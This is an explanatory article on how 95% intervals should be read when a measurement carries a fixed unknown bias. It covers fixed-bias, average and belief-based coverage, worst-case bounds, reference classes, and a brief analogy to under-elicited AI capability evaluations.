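# What 95% coverage means when a measurement has a constant, unknown bias

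## Constant bias and the usual meaning of a 95% interval

A 95% interval is a range reported with a measurement or estimate, such as a voltage or a vote share, and claimed to contain the true value with 95% probability, or at least 95% confidence. The 95% usually means that if the same people measured the same thing in the same way many times, and calculated a new interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value. This requires errors that vary between repetitions and average out to zero. Many measurements also have an error of unknown size that stays the same every time. Metrologists, who specialize in measurement, have argued since the 1970s about what a 95% claim can mean for such measurements, and the same doubt applies to claims about what AI models can and cannot do.

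### A balance that reads high

Suppose that a laboratory weighs one steel object again and again on a balance. It adjusted the balance beforehand against a reference weight whose real mass is slightly less than its certified mass, so the balance reads slightly high, and nobody in the laboratory knows by how much. Every result y is then a sum of three parts:

y = θ + β + ε

Here θ is the true value of the measurand, the quantity the laboratory wants to measure (in this case, the mass of the object). The bias β is an error that is the same in every repetition of the measurement, such as the 50 micrograms (µg) that the light reference weight adds to each result. The random error ε varies from one repetition to the next with standard deviation σ, for example because a draught presses on the pan during one weighing but not the next.

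Whether an error averages away can depend on how the measurand is defined. Willink, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability*, imagines a rod with one rough end and a probe that records the rod's length at n random points on that end. If the measurand is the rod's mean length, the error of the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If the measurand is the length at one unknown point that a client will later care about, the standard deviation is √(σ²/n + σ²), even though the data and their average are the same.

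To see what averaging does for the balance, add up n results and divide by n:

ȳ = θ + β + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)/n

The sum contains both θ and β n times, so dividing by n leaves them unchanged. The random errors partly cancel. If they are independent of one another, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to nσ², so the average has a variance of nσ²/n² = σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 100 µg, the standard deviation is 50 µg after 4 weighings, 10 µg after 100 and 1 µg after 10,000. But β stays at 50 µg, so the average approaches θ + 50 µg. The laboratory cannot detect this bias from the scatter of its results, because adding a constant to every result does not change the differences between them.

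### Coverage, confidence and belief

Coverage is the proportion of intervals in a stated set of cases that contain the true value. If 100 laboratories each report an interval for a mass and 93 of the intervals contain it, the coverage is 93%. The set of cases is called the ensemble. It may be real, such as all the weighings one laboratory did last year, or imagined, such as endless repetitions of a single weighing.

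A confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least the stated proportion of repetitions, whatever that value is. Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, construct one for Boltzmann's constant. They assume an unbiased method with normally distributed errors, and take the average of n observations plus or minus a multiple of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the observations. Before the observations are made, this procedure has a probability of 0.95 of producing an interval that contains the constant. Afterwards, the interval and the constant are both fixed. Frequentist statisticians use probability only for the outcomes of repeatable processes, so they then say only that they are "95% confident" that the interval contains the constant.

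The 95% guarantee holds only if the measurement is unbiased. With a constant bias β, the interval ȳ ± 1.96σ/√n contains θ only when the sum of β and the averaged random error is at most 1.96σ/√n in absolute value. As n grows, this limit shrinks towards zero while β stays the same, so for any nonzero β the coverage over repetitions falls towards zero.

Bayesian statisticians also attach probabilities to fixed unknowns. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about an unknown before seeing the data. For example, a metrologist who has handled many certified weights might believe, before any weighing, that β is as likely to be positive as negative and is probably within 160 µg of zero. Bayesians combine the prior with the data to calculate a credible interval. If it is a 95% interval, the metrologist now considers it 95% probable that the mass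 lies inside it. With priors that favour no particular value of Boltzmann's constant, Willink and White get a credible interval with the same end points as their confidence interval, so a reader who has only the end points cannot tell which kind of interval it is.

### How a constant error got a standard deviation

Before 1980 laboratories had no common way of reporting a bias. According to Willink and White, laboratories usually combined random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but simply added biases, which they called systematic errors. Random errors of 3 and 4 units would combine to 5, while biases of the same sizes would combine to 7. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to work out a recommendation with the national laboratories. The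 BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 of them, and 21 replied. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they agreed unanimously only that a standard deviation should describe the random errors, and their opinions on systematic errors differed widely.

The BIPM then convened experts from 11 national laboratories, who in 1980 wrote a short recommendation, INC-1; its full English text is in NIST's *Uncertainty of Measurement Results*. Instead of dividing the components of uncertainty into random and systematic, the experts classified them by how a laboratory evaluates them. Category A holds the components evaluated by statistical methods, and category B holds the rest. For each component in category B, the laboratory should supply a number to use as a variance. The experts described these numbers as "approximations to the corresponding variances, the existence of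 which is assumed". This assumption is crucial for β, which never changes and so has no variance over repetitions of one weighing. The recommendation leaves open what other set of cases the variance might refer to.

The international committee approved the recommendation in 1981 and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write detailed rules. These came out in 1993 as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). The current text, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), is the 1995 edition with minor corrections.

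In the GUM, a Type A evaluation uses repeated observations. In one of the GUM's examples, 20 temperature observations have an average of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the uncertainty of the average is 1.49/√20 = 0.33 °C. A Type B evaluation uses other information, such as earlier data, manufacturers' specifications, calibration certificates, handbooks or general experience. If a certificate gives the mass of a one-kilogram steel weight with an uncertainty of 240 µg at three standard deviations, the standard deviation is 240/3 = 80 µg. If a laboratory knows only the limits of an error, it may treat every value between them as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of half the width of the range divided by √3.

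Type A and Type B mean something different from random and systematic. JCGM points out that a random component in one measurement can become a systematic one in the next. For example, the certified mass of the reference weight includes the random errors made when it was weighed for certification, and those errors are a bias for everyone who later uses the weight.

Once β has a standard deviation τ, the laboratory can combine it with the random error by adding variances, as for any independent quantities. The combined standard deviation is √(σ² + τ²) for a single result and √(σ²/n + τ²) for an average of n. If σ = 100 µg and the laboratory makes 25 weighings with a reference weight that has τ = 80 µg, the random part is 20 µg and the combined figure is √(20² + 80²), or about 82 µg. JCGM allows a laboratory to double this figure for a level of confidence of roughly 95% when the overall distribution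 is close to normal, which gives ±165 µg. Without the bias term, the interval would have been ±40 µg. After 10,000 weighings the combined figure is still about 80 µg, so more weighings cannot narrow the interval below about ±160 µg.

Giving β a standard deviation therefore does not make it average out. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors that a laboratory calibrates against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and then connects in series. All ten resistors share the standard's error, so their uncertainties add directly, to 1 ohm. Adding them in quadrature would give 0.32 ohm, which is wrong because it treats the errors as independent.

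The rule also assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every bias it knows about, so the remaining error has an expected value of zero. But some errors go in only one direction. For example, a chemist who adds reagent until a signal triggers always adds slightly too much. JCGM recommends assigning a distribution to this excess. If the excess is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum C, the chemist should correct for the mean excess, C/2, and include a variance of C²/12 in the uncertainty. Widening the interval on both sides without this correction would leave the estimate too high by C/2 on average.

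A τ that comes from judgement is a Type B figure, and it can be wrong because the information behind it is wrong or incomplete. JCGM accepts that the calculation cannot include a systematic effect nobody has recognised. It defends the use of judgement by noting that statistical estimates are uncertain too, since a standard deviation from 10 observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from 50 by about 10%. This is a fair point about small samples, but it concerns only the noise in a Type A figure.

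There is also disagreement about what τ describes. Willink and White cite the report that accompanied the 1980 recommendation, where the working group wrote of an "underlying population" and let the experimenter choose whether its shape was normal or rectangular. On their interpretation, a bias is one draw from a population of errors, and its standard deviation is the spread of that population. JCGM holds instead that the recommendation implicitly treats probability as degree of belief, meaning the odds at which a rational person would bet. It considers a method that, much like the balance, has an unknown fixed offset that no repetition can sample. JCGM argues that on a strictly frequency-based view the laboratory could not include that offset in its uncertainty, whereas a distribution describing degree of belief about the offset has a standard deviation like any other. Both interpretations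 lead to the same arithmetic, which is perhaps why the recommendation could win agreement without settling the matter. Willink and White also charge that the GUM mixes the two kinds of probability.

### The official definitions

The same joint committee maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology. JCGM published the current, third edition in 2008 and reissued it with minor corrections in 2012; ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) is a draft of its successor, open for public enquiry until 2 July 2026. JCGM's entry most relevant to the 95% is *coverage probability*, the probability that a given coverage interval contains "the set of true quantity values of a measurand". A coverage interval is one that contains those values "with a stated probability, based on the information available". JCGM adds in a note that a coverage interval "should not be termed 'confidence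 interval' to avoid confusion with the statistical ...". In the GUM, JCGM reserves the statistical term for cases in which, among other conditions, every component of the uncertainty comes from a Type A evaluation, a condition that an interval including a judgement about β does not meet.

Neither definition specifies what the probability is counted over. In the balance example, the object has one mass and the interval has two fixed ends, so under the first definition the mass either lies between them or does not. A probability of 95% has to refer to other weighings, other balances or somebody's state of belief, and the definition mentions none of these. The phrase "based on the information available" suggests belief, but it would fit equally well the set of all measurements that rest on information of the same quality. The note rules out a name for the interval but does not specify a set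 of cases. National institutes can be more definite. Possolo (2015), in *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, defines a coverage region as a set of values that, with specified probability, "is believed to include the true value", and he takes probabilities to describe states of knowledge.

The 95% can therefore be read in three ways. As fixed-bias coverage, it is the proportion of repeated weighings whose intervals contain θ while β stays at its actual value. As average coverage, it is the proportion of intervals that contain θ over an ensemble in which β varies, for instance over many laboratories with many reference weights. As degree of belief, it is how sure someone should be that θ lies in this one interval, given the data and a prior for β. The balance's ±165 µg interval has 95% average coverage if 80 µg is the spread of β over the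 ensemble. It supports a 95% degree of belief if 80 µg accurately summarizes what the laboratory knows about β and the laboratory had no earlier information about the object's mass. Its fixed-bias coverage could be anywhere from nearly 100% to nearly zero, depending on β.

When a developer tests an AI model for a dangerous ability using prompts, tools or effort that draw out less than the model can do, the score has the same form, θ + β + ε, where β is negative and of unknown size. More test questions and attempts shrink ε, but they don't change β if the developer draws out the model's ability the same way each time.

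## Coverage over repetitions with the bias held fixed

Under the strictest reading of a 95% claim, only things that change when someone repeats the measurement have probabilities. In the balance example, the draughts change but the reference weight does not. Zech, a physicist who prefers other methods, explains in *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals* that the stated coverage must hold whatever the true values of the unknown parameters. The bias β is one of these parameters. It affects every result, although it is not the quantity being measured, so the 95% must hold for every value β could have.

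There is also a practical reason to hold the bias fixed. Suppose a factory sends every part it makes to one laboratory, which always uses the same reference weight. All the factory's intervals then share one β. If β is large, far more than 5% of them miss the true value, nearly always in the same direction. It doesn't help the factory that another laboratory has a better weight and is almost always right.

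### The coverage formula

Suppose that the laboratory reports the interval y ± c. It contains θ if y is within c of θ, and since y = θ + β + ε, this means that β + ε lies between −c and c. Subtracting β, the random error ε must lie between −c − β and c − β. If ε is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the probability of this is

Φ((c − β)/σ) − Φ((−c − β)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x. The true value θ has dropped out, so the coverage is the same for light and heavy objects.

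In this example, masses are in units of 100 µg, the balance has σ = 1, and the reference weight has τ = 1. Adding variances gives a half-width of c = 1.96 × √(1² + 1²) = 2.77 for a single reading. If β = 2, the coverage is Φ(0.77) − Φ(−4.77), or 78.0%. The table gives the coverage for other biases and for averages of n readings, where σ/√n replaces σ and the laboratory recalculates c.

| Bias β | 1 reading (c = 2.77) | 10 readings (c = 2.06) | 100 readings (c = 1.97) | 1,000 readings (c = 1.96) |
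|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1 | 96.2% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 57.0% | 38.1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 0.1% | about 0% | about 0% |

With a single reading, the interval has at least 95% coverage only if β is within about 1.13 units of zero.

### Why more readings can make the 95% worse

For the laboratory with β = 2, more readings reduce the coverage. Its results centre on θ + 2. With one reading, the interval extends 2.77 units to either side, so it contains θ unless the random error is above 0.77 or, very rarely, far below zero. With 100 readings, the half-width is only 1.97, so the interval contains θ only if the averaged random error is below −0.03, which happens 38% of the time. With 10,000 readings, the laboratory estimates θ + 2 very precisely, but the interval is slightly too narrow to reach θ. The averaged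 error is almost never far enough below zero to make up the difference, so the coverage is close to 0%.

As n grows, c approaches 1.96τ and the random error disappears. The coverage therefore tends to 100% for a laboratory whose bias is smaller than 1.96τ, and to 0% for one whose bias is larger. If the biases of many laboratories were normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the average coverage over laboratories would tend to 95%, but the coverage for a laboratory with β = 2 would still tend to 0%. That laboratory would do better to weigh the object against several independently certified reference weights, because part of β would then vary between readings and partly average out.

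### Assuming a bound on the bias

No fixed c gives 95% coverage for every β, because the coverage falls to zero as |β| grows. A frequentist therefore needs an assumption that limits β. The simplest is that β lies between −B and B for some bound B. The laboratory then widens the interval until its coverage is at least 95% for every β in that range. Willink notes that classical statisticians often treat systematic errors by assuming their worst-case values, whereas Bayesians treat them probabilistically.

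To do this, it only has to check the two ends of the range. The derivative of the coverage with respect to β is

[φ((c + β)/σ) − φ((c − β)/σ)]/σ

where φ is the density of the normal distribution, the bell curve. If β is positive, c + β is further from zero than c − β, so the first density is smaller and the derivative is negative. The coverage therefore falls as β moves away from zero, and by symmetry it falls at the same rate in the other direction. Its lowest value is at β = ±B, so c must satisfy

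Φ((c − B)/σ) − Φ((−c − B)/σ) = 0.95

If σ = 1 and B = 2, the solution is c ≈ 3.64, because Φ(1.64) is about 0.95 and the other term is negligible. The coverage is then 95% at β = 2, 99.6% at β = 1 and 99.97% at β = 0.

The laboratory could instead add the bound to its usual margin, but the result, 2 + 1.96 = 3.96, is wider than necessary. If a balance reads 2 units high, its readings are almost never too low by more than the margin. The laboratory can therefore allow the whole 5% for errors on the high side, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.64.

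More readings no longer reduce the coverage below 95%. With 100 readings and B = 2, the half-width is 2 + 0.16 = 2.16, and the coverage is at least 95% for every β within the bound. However, the half-width can never fall below B.

### Grabe's case for treating biases as constants

The German metrologist Michael Grabe has argued since 1978 that laboratories should handle unknown systematic errors through worst-case bounds. As Grabe recounts in *Generalized Gaussian Error Calculus*, Gauss knew about constant errors but left it to experimenters to get rid of them. When this proved impossible, metrologists fitted constant errors into Gauss's formulas by giving each one a probability distribution, typically a uniform one between two symmetric limits. Grabe objects that a quantity that stays constant over time has no probability density, even if a random process produced it, as happened with the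 mass of the reference weight. He also objects that a distribution centred on zero has an expected value of zero, whereas a constant error shifts the average of all the results.

Neither objection applies if the distribution expresses degree of belief, as JCGM holds. A mean of zero then reflects only that the laboratory doesn't know whether the error is positive or negative. But coverage is still 38% for the laboratory with β = 2. Grabe is right that intervals based on such a distribution can regularly miss the true value when the same people repeat the same measurement.

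*On Measurement Uncertainties Derived from "Metrological Statistics"*, which Grabe wrote for a 2001 symposium, sets out a replacement for adding variances. The laboratory calculates Student's confidence interval for the random error from the standard deviation of the observations, then adds the largest possible bias to each side. In the balance example, the 25 weighings have a standard deviation of 100 µg, so their mean has a standard error of 20 µg. Student's factor for 25 observations is 2.06, which makes the random part 2.06 × 20 = 41 µg. If the certificate's 240 µg is a strict limit on the bias, the total is ±281 µg, compared with ±165 µg from adding variances.

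Grabe doesn't attach a probability to the combined interval, because it mixes a statistical part with a non-statistical one. He expects it to contain the true value with "reasonable certainty". This is more cautious than necessary. Student's interval contains θ + β in 95% of repetitions, and whenever it does, extending it on each side by the bound on the bias makes it contain θ too. The combined interval therefore has at least 95% coverage for every bias within the bound, although the bound itself has no probability attached.

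### Bounded biases in econometrics

Econometricians arrived at the same kind of interval while working on other problems. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, studied averages when some of the data are missing. Suppose a pollster contacts 1,000 people, 800 of them answer, and 60% of those say yes. The true share is 48% if the other 200 would all have said no, and 68% if they would all have said yes. The midpoint, 58%, therefore has an unknown bias of up to 10 percentage points. Polling 100,000 people with the same response rate would not reduce that bias.

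Imbens and Manski's insight was that the true share can be close to only one of the two limits, so the pollster need only allow for a 5% error at one end. The standard error of each limit is 1.4 points if the response rate is known. Multiplying by 1.64 and extending the limits by the result gives an interval from 45.7% to 70.3%. However, this shortcut fails when almost everyone responds. The two limits then nearly coincide, the true share is close to both, and the coverage falls towards 90%. Imbens and Manski therefore replaced 1.64 with a number C that solves

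Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Δ is the distance between the limits and s is the standard error. C is 1.96 when the limits coincide and falls to 1.64 as they move apart. With Δ = 2B, s = σ and c = B + Cσ, this is the same equation as the one for the balance.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's most general result contained a hidden assumption about how precisely a researcher can estimate Δ. A laboratory that fixes B in advance avoids this problem because it has no Δ to estimate.

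*Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) applies the idea to estimates of a curve's height at one point. Researchers often fit a straight line to the nearby data, which biases the estimate if the curve bends. A limit on how sharply the curve can bend gives a bound on this bias. Armstrong and Kolesár multiply the standard error by a number that depends on the ratio of the bound to the standard error. For 95% coverage, the multiplier is 1.96 if the ratio is 0, 2.18 if it is 0.5, 2.65 if it is 1 and 3.65 if it is 2. If the bias is half a standard error and researchers still use 1.96, coverage is 92.1%. If they also use data from a neighbourhood 50% wider, the ratio rises to 1.38 and coverage falls to 71.9%.

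Armstrong and Kolesár tested the method on a study of Head Start, a US programme for poor children. In 1965 the government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for Head Start funding. Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties just above and below the cutoff, using three ranges of counties, and estimated that the help prevented between 1.1 and 1.9 deaths per 100,000. Their p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the help had no effect) were 0.036, 0.081 and 0.027. Armstrong and Kolesár allowed for the bias, using limits on the bend that would justify Ludwig and Miller's choices of range, and got 0.100, 0.125 and 0.047. They considered these limits very optimistic. With a limit estimated by a rule of thumb, the 95% interval ran from 6.35 fewer deaths to 0.01 more.

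### Where the bound comes from

Repeated measurements cannot supply the bound on β, because their scatter is the same whatever β is. Related results hold in more complex cases. Armstrong and Kolesár cite proofs by Low and others that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate the limit on a curve's bend from the data and still keep its coverage for every curve within that limit.

Comparing measurements that have different biases provides some information, but only in one direction. Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon (2020), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models*, show that for their regression problem the data can give a lower confidence limit for the bound, but not an informative upper one. Laboratories face something similar. If m laboratories weigh the same object with equally precise balances, a formula that Grabe derives implies that the squared deviations from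 their common average add up to an expected total of

(m − 1)σ² + Σ(βᵢ − β̄)²

where βᵢ is the bias of laboratory i and β̄ is the average bias. A large total is evidence that some of the biases are large. A small total does not show that they are small, because the laboratories might all have calibrated their weights against the same faulty standard, and a shared bias cancels out of the formula.

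The first reply to this objection is that everyone who reports a 95% interval relies on a bound on the bias, whether or not they state it. A laboratory that claims 95% fixed-bias coverage is assuming that the bias is at most 1.13 if it reports the ±2.77 interval, or at most 1.81 if it reports the ±1.97 interval from 100 readings. Armstrong and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that researchers have to state the bound. A standard deviation for β also has to come from outside the repetitions, often from the same certificate.

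A laboratory can also calculate how large the bias would have to be to change its conclusion, which Armstrong and colleagues call the breakdown value. Suppose an object must weigh less than a legal limit, and the average of 25 weighings is 300 µg below that limit. The allowance for random error is 1.64 × 20 = 33 µg, so the conclusion that the object is under the limit holds for any bound on the bias up to 267 µg. Readers who know the balance's history can then judge whether it could read more than 267 µg low.

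These replies don't remove the difficulty, because a bound, unlike a standard deviation, allows no exceptions. If the 240 µg on the certificate is three standard deviations of a normal distribution, about one weight in 370 has a larger error. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026), which uses the same formula to combine data from different sources, states that the guarantee covers only discrepancies within the stated limits. If the laboratory assumes B = 2 but β is actually 3, the original problem returns, with coverage of 74% for one reading and practically zero for 100.

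### What the guarantee costs

Another objection is that worst-case intervals are too wide for most laboratories. With σ = 1 and B = 2, a laboratory with no bias reports ±3.64 when ±1.96 would have been enough. The excess width grows with the number of biases. If a measurement has ten unknown biases of up to 1 unit each, Grabe's method adds the limits to get 10 units, as if every bias were at its limit and all had the same sign. If the laboratory instead treated the biases as independent and each equally likely to lie anywhere within its limits, adding the variances would give a 95% margin of about 3.6. Grabe admits that his method may overestimate the uncertainty, but replies that the calculation also neglects some smaller errors, and that metrologists have a special duty to locate true values reliably because their work links theory and experiment.

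The extra width also means that the interval can miss real differences. Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, calls the range of differences that such an interval may fail to detect its "dead zone", and shows that it extends to twice the bound on each side. Suppose that the bound B is 240 µg and a laboratory checks whether an object has its nominal mass. The object is 400 µg too heavy, but the balance reads 240 µg low. Even after endless weighings, the average is only 160 µg above the nominal mass, so the interval of ±240 µg still contains the nominal mass and the laboratory cannot rule it out.

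The intervals are long because they guarantee coverage for every bias within the bound. Armstrong and Kolesár conclude that no other method with this guarantee can produce substantially shorter intervals than theirs. Freeman proves that the loss of power is also unavoidable. A laboratory with a small bias cannot report a shorter interval, because it cannot tell from its data that the bias is small.

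Whether the guarantee justifies wider intervals depends on who relies on them. A factory that sends all its parts to one laboratory has good reason to accept the extra width, since it has no other laboratories whose errors might balance out. A regulator who reads reports from hundreds of laboratories may care only about the share of all intervals that contain the true value, and for that purpose it is unnecessary to make every interval wide enough for the worst laboratory.

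## Coverage over an ensemble of laboratories, methods or problems

For a regulator who reads reports from hundreds of laboratories, biases act like random errors because each laboratory has its own. Some laboratories' reference weights are slightly light, others are slightly heavy, and a few are badly wrong. The 95% can then be the share of all the reported intervals that contain the true value.

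### Averaging over the biases

Treat each laboratory's bias as one draw from a population of biases with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The error of a single result is y − θ = β + ε. If β and ε are independent, their variances add up to σ² + τ². If both are normally distributed, so is their sum, and a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time:

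P(|β + ε| ≤ 1.96√(σ² + τ²)) = 0.95

The interval y ± 1.96√(σ² + τ²) contains θ whenever |β + ε| is at most 1.96√(σ² + τ²), so its average coverage is exactly 95% for any values of θ, σ and τ. A laboratory gets this interval by adding variances as the GUM recommends, and the derivation doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

With σ = τ = 1, the interval is ±2.77, which has a fixed-bias coverage of 99.4% for a laboratory with no bias and 41.0% for one with β = 3. The average coverage is the mean of all such figures, weighted by how common each bias is:

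average coverage = ∫ C(β) f(β) dβ

where C(β) is the fixed-bias coverage at β and f is the density of the population of biases. About 74% of the laboratories have a bias within 1.13 units of zero, and their intervals contain the true value about 98% of the time. The other 26% succeed only about 85% of the time. The overall rate is 95%, although hardly any laboratory has exactly that rate.

After many readings, nearly every laboratory's own coverage is close to either 100% or 0%, and the 95% becomes the percentage of laboratories whose intervals contain the true value.

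The average coverage depends on the mean and shape of the distribution of biases. If all the laboratories trace their weights to one faulty standard, so that their biases centre on 1 instead of 0, the average coverage of the ±2.77 interval is only 89%. If 90% of laboratories have no bias and the other 10% have biases of ±3.16τ, the standard deviation is still τ, but the coverage after many readings is 90%. If the biases are instead spread evenly between −1.73τ and 1.73τ, the coverage after many readings is 100%. When the mean is zero and τ is correct, the average coverage is at least 74%, by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can be far from its mean.

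### A long run of different problems

Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, pointed out that the long run could be made up of different estimation problems, so the ensemble doesn't have to consist of laboratories that weigh the same object. Willink and White likewise describe the success rate as the proportion of intervals that contain the true values in independent measurement problems. A metrologist might measure a mass, then a voltage, then a temperature. Each problem has its own true value, random error and population of biases, but if each interval has a 95% chance of containing its true value, about 95% of the metrologist's intervals will contain it in the long run.

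However, the problems must be independent. Over 1,000 independent problems, the proportion of successes will usually be between 93.6% and 96.4%. If the metrologist instead makes 1,000 weighings with one reference weight, all the intervals share one bias, and the proportion will be close to the coverage for that fixed bias, such as 78% if β = 2.

Rounding in a digital display can cause an error that is constant for each object but varies between objects. A balance that rounds to the nearest gram and has no other error always shows 10 g for an object of 10.4 g, an error of 0.4 g. For an object of 11.1 g, the error is always 0.1 g. If the true masses are spread evenly between whole grams, the interval of the reading ± 0.475 g contains the true mass for 95% of objects, but it never does for an object of 10.49 g.

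Engineers use the same idea. Willink and White quote a textbook by Hugh Coleman and Glenn Steele, who helped develop standards for American mechanical and aerospace engineers. Coleman and Steele treat a systematic error as "a single realization drawn from some statistical parent distribution of possible systematic errors". The parent distribution is the population that the bias came from. For example, the error in a calibration certificate is one of many that the same calibration process could have produced.

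### Willink's extended classical statistics

In his book, Willink builds a theory of measurement uncertainty on parent distributions. He accepts that many of its ideas fall outside classical statistics and calls the approach "extended classical statistics". He proposes two alternatives to the classical confidence interval. An average confidence interval must reach the stated coverage rate only on average over the values that unknown parameters take in practice. A conditional confidence interval must reach it among the cases that share some known feature of the actual measurement.

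Averaging over the bias β does not require a distribution for the true value. The 95% coverage holds whatever the object's true value, and only the bias varies between cases. A Bayesian analysis needs a distribution for both. If a calibration laboratory has certified thousands of weights, other laboratories could in principle reweigh a sample and measure the spread of the errors, so the distribution of β need not be a matter of opinion.

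*Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, a Bayesian primer from 1995, criticizes experimenters who treat systematic uncertainties statistically to avoid adding twenty or more of them linearly, without noticing or caring that this violates frequentist principles. The criticism is fair if they claim 95% coverage for a fixed bias, but not if they state that the 95% is an average over a population of biases and that population exists. Willink (2022), in *An enhanced method for the evaluation of measurement uncertainty*, treats measurement as a procedure that incurs errors. He calls his method "neo-classical" and claims that this approach follows the correct interpretation of the 1980 recommendation.

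### Rebuilding a particle detector

Particle physicists have compared different ensembles by simulation. Their problem is to estimate how strong a signal is from the number of events a detector records. The count varies randomly, following the Poisson distribution, around an average of

b + e·s

where s is the signal, b is the background of unrelated events and e is the detector's efficiency, which determines how much of the signal it records. The physicists have only an estimate of e, perhaps with an uncertainty of 40%. An error in this estimate affects the whole experiment in the same way, so it acts as a bias, although it multiplies the signal instead of adding to it.

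Conrad, Botner and colleagues, in *Coverage of Confidence Intervals for Poisson Statistics in Presence of Systematic Uncertainties*, studied a method that Robert Cousins and Virgil Highland proposed in 1992. For each possible signal, a physicist averages the Poisson probabilities over the efficiencies the detector might have, usually weighted by a normal distribution around the estimate. The physicist then uses these averaged probabilities to construct a confidence interval for the signal. In an example from Tegenfeldt and Conrad's *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation*, a detector records 4 events when the expected background is 2. The 90% interval for the signal runs from 0 to 6.59 if the efficiency is known exactly, and from 0 to 8.99 if its uncertainty is 40%.

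In a note for a 2002 conference, Conrad and colleagues asked how often such intervals contain the true signal. They found that this depends on what varies between the imagined experiments, and they considered three possibilities.

The first is that only the count varies. Conrad and colleagues kept the efficiency fixed and calculated the coverage directly from the Poisson distribution. Their intervals contained the true signal more often than intervals without the efficiency uncertainty, whose coverage already exceeded the required 90% because counts are whole numbers. The coverage is higher because the intervals are widened to allow for an error in the efficiency, while the calculation sets the true efficiency equal to its estimate. This case of zero error corresponds to β = 0 for the balance. If the true efficiency were far from the estimate, the coverage could be much lower.

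The second possibility is that every experiment has a new true efficiency. Conrad and colleagues simulated this by drawing an efficiency from the normal distribution used to construct the intervals, then drawing a count from the Poisson distribution for that efficiency. The uncertainty now added no extra coverage, as it must when the simulation and the intervals use the same distribution. This result is analogous to the 95% average coverage for the balance. But Conrad and colleagues point out that getting a new efficiency for each repetition of a real experiment would in principle require rebuilding the detector each time.

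In the third possibility, the detector stays the same but the physicists re-estimate its efficiency before each experiment and get a slightly different answer. Conrad and colleagues consider this more typical of particle physics. Testing it takes more computing time because each experiment needs its own set of intervals, so they made only preliminary tests, with true signals of 3 and 6, no background and a 40% uncertainty. Coverage rose from about 92% to about 94%, where 90% was required.

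Tegenfeldt and Conrad later studied the third kind of ensemble more systematically. They found that coverage was 2 to 4% too high for efficiency uncertainties of up to 40%. For true signals above 6, the average coverage rose from 92% with no efficiency uncertainty to 94% with an uncertainty of 40%. Uncertainty about the background generally had less effect.

In the balance example, rebuilding the detector is like buying a new reference weight for every weighing, and estimating the efficiency again is like sending the same weight back for a new certificate. Either way, the difference between the certified and the real mass varies with standard deviation τ, and the average coverage is 95%. The two ensembles give different results for the detector because the interval calculation treats the true efficiency as distributed around the estimate, whereas in the simulation the estimate is distributed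 around the true efficiency. Tegenfeldt and Conrad explain that, at least for normal distributions, switching between these distributions assumes that all true efficiencies were equally likely beforehand.

These good results may not hold at higher confidence levels or when physicists combine several experiments. Conrad and Tegenfeldt tested only 90% intervals in *Likelihood Ratio Intervals with Bayesian Treatment of Uncertainties*. They warn that another physicist had found that an uncertain background made coverage too low at the very high confidence levels used to claim discoveries. Joel Heinrich had found coverage too low in combined experiments for fully Bayesian intervals that treat all efficiencies as equally likely, although a different prior fixed the problem in his example.

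Repeating the estimate of the bias is attractive because it requires no population of detectors. *Errors on Errors* (Cowan, 2019) describes the usual formulation, in which the bias is a fixed parameter and its best estimate is the random variable. A laboratory with a single reference weight can also use this ensemble by imagining the certification repeated. However, its actual weighings all rely on one certificate, so the fraction of its intervals that contain the true value still depends on the error in that certificate.

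### Which population?

A bias belongs to many populations at once, and they can have different spreads. This is the reference-class problem, familiar from insurance, where a driver's risk of an accident depends on whether the insurer classifies the driver by age, by town or by type of car. Imagine that a laboratory reports ±2.77 for a single reading with σ = 1, and that metrologists have measured the spread of biases in four groups of reference weights to which its weight belongs:

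| Population of weights | τ | Average coverage of ±2.77 | Half-width needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same supplier | 0.5 | 98.7% | 2.19 |
| All laboratories in the country | 1 | 95.0% | 2.77 |
| All weights the laboratory has owned | 1.5 | 87.6% | 3.53 |
| Same type and age | 2 | 78.5% | 4.38 |

All four coverage figures are correct for the same interval, but none of them is the probability that the interval covers the true value for this laboratory's own weight, which has only one bias.

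The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For example, a laboratory that knows its weight's supplier, type and age should look for weights that match on all three. But there may be only three such weights, and a standard deviation calculated from three values is uncertain by about half. If the laboratory narrows the class until it contains only its own weight, β no longer varies across the ensemble, and the average coverage becomes fixed-bias coverage. The laboratory therefore has to compromise between relevance and sample size, and competent metrologists can compromise differently.

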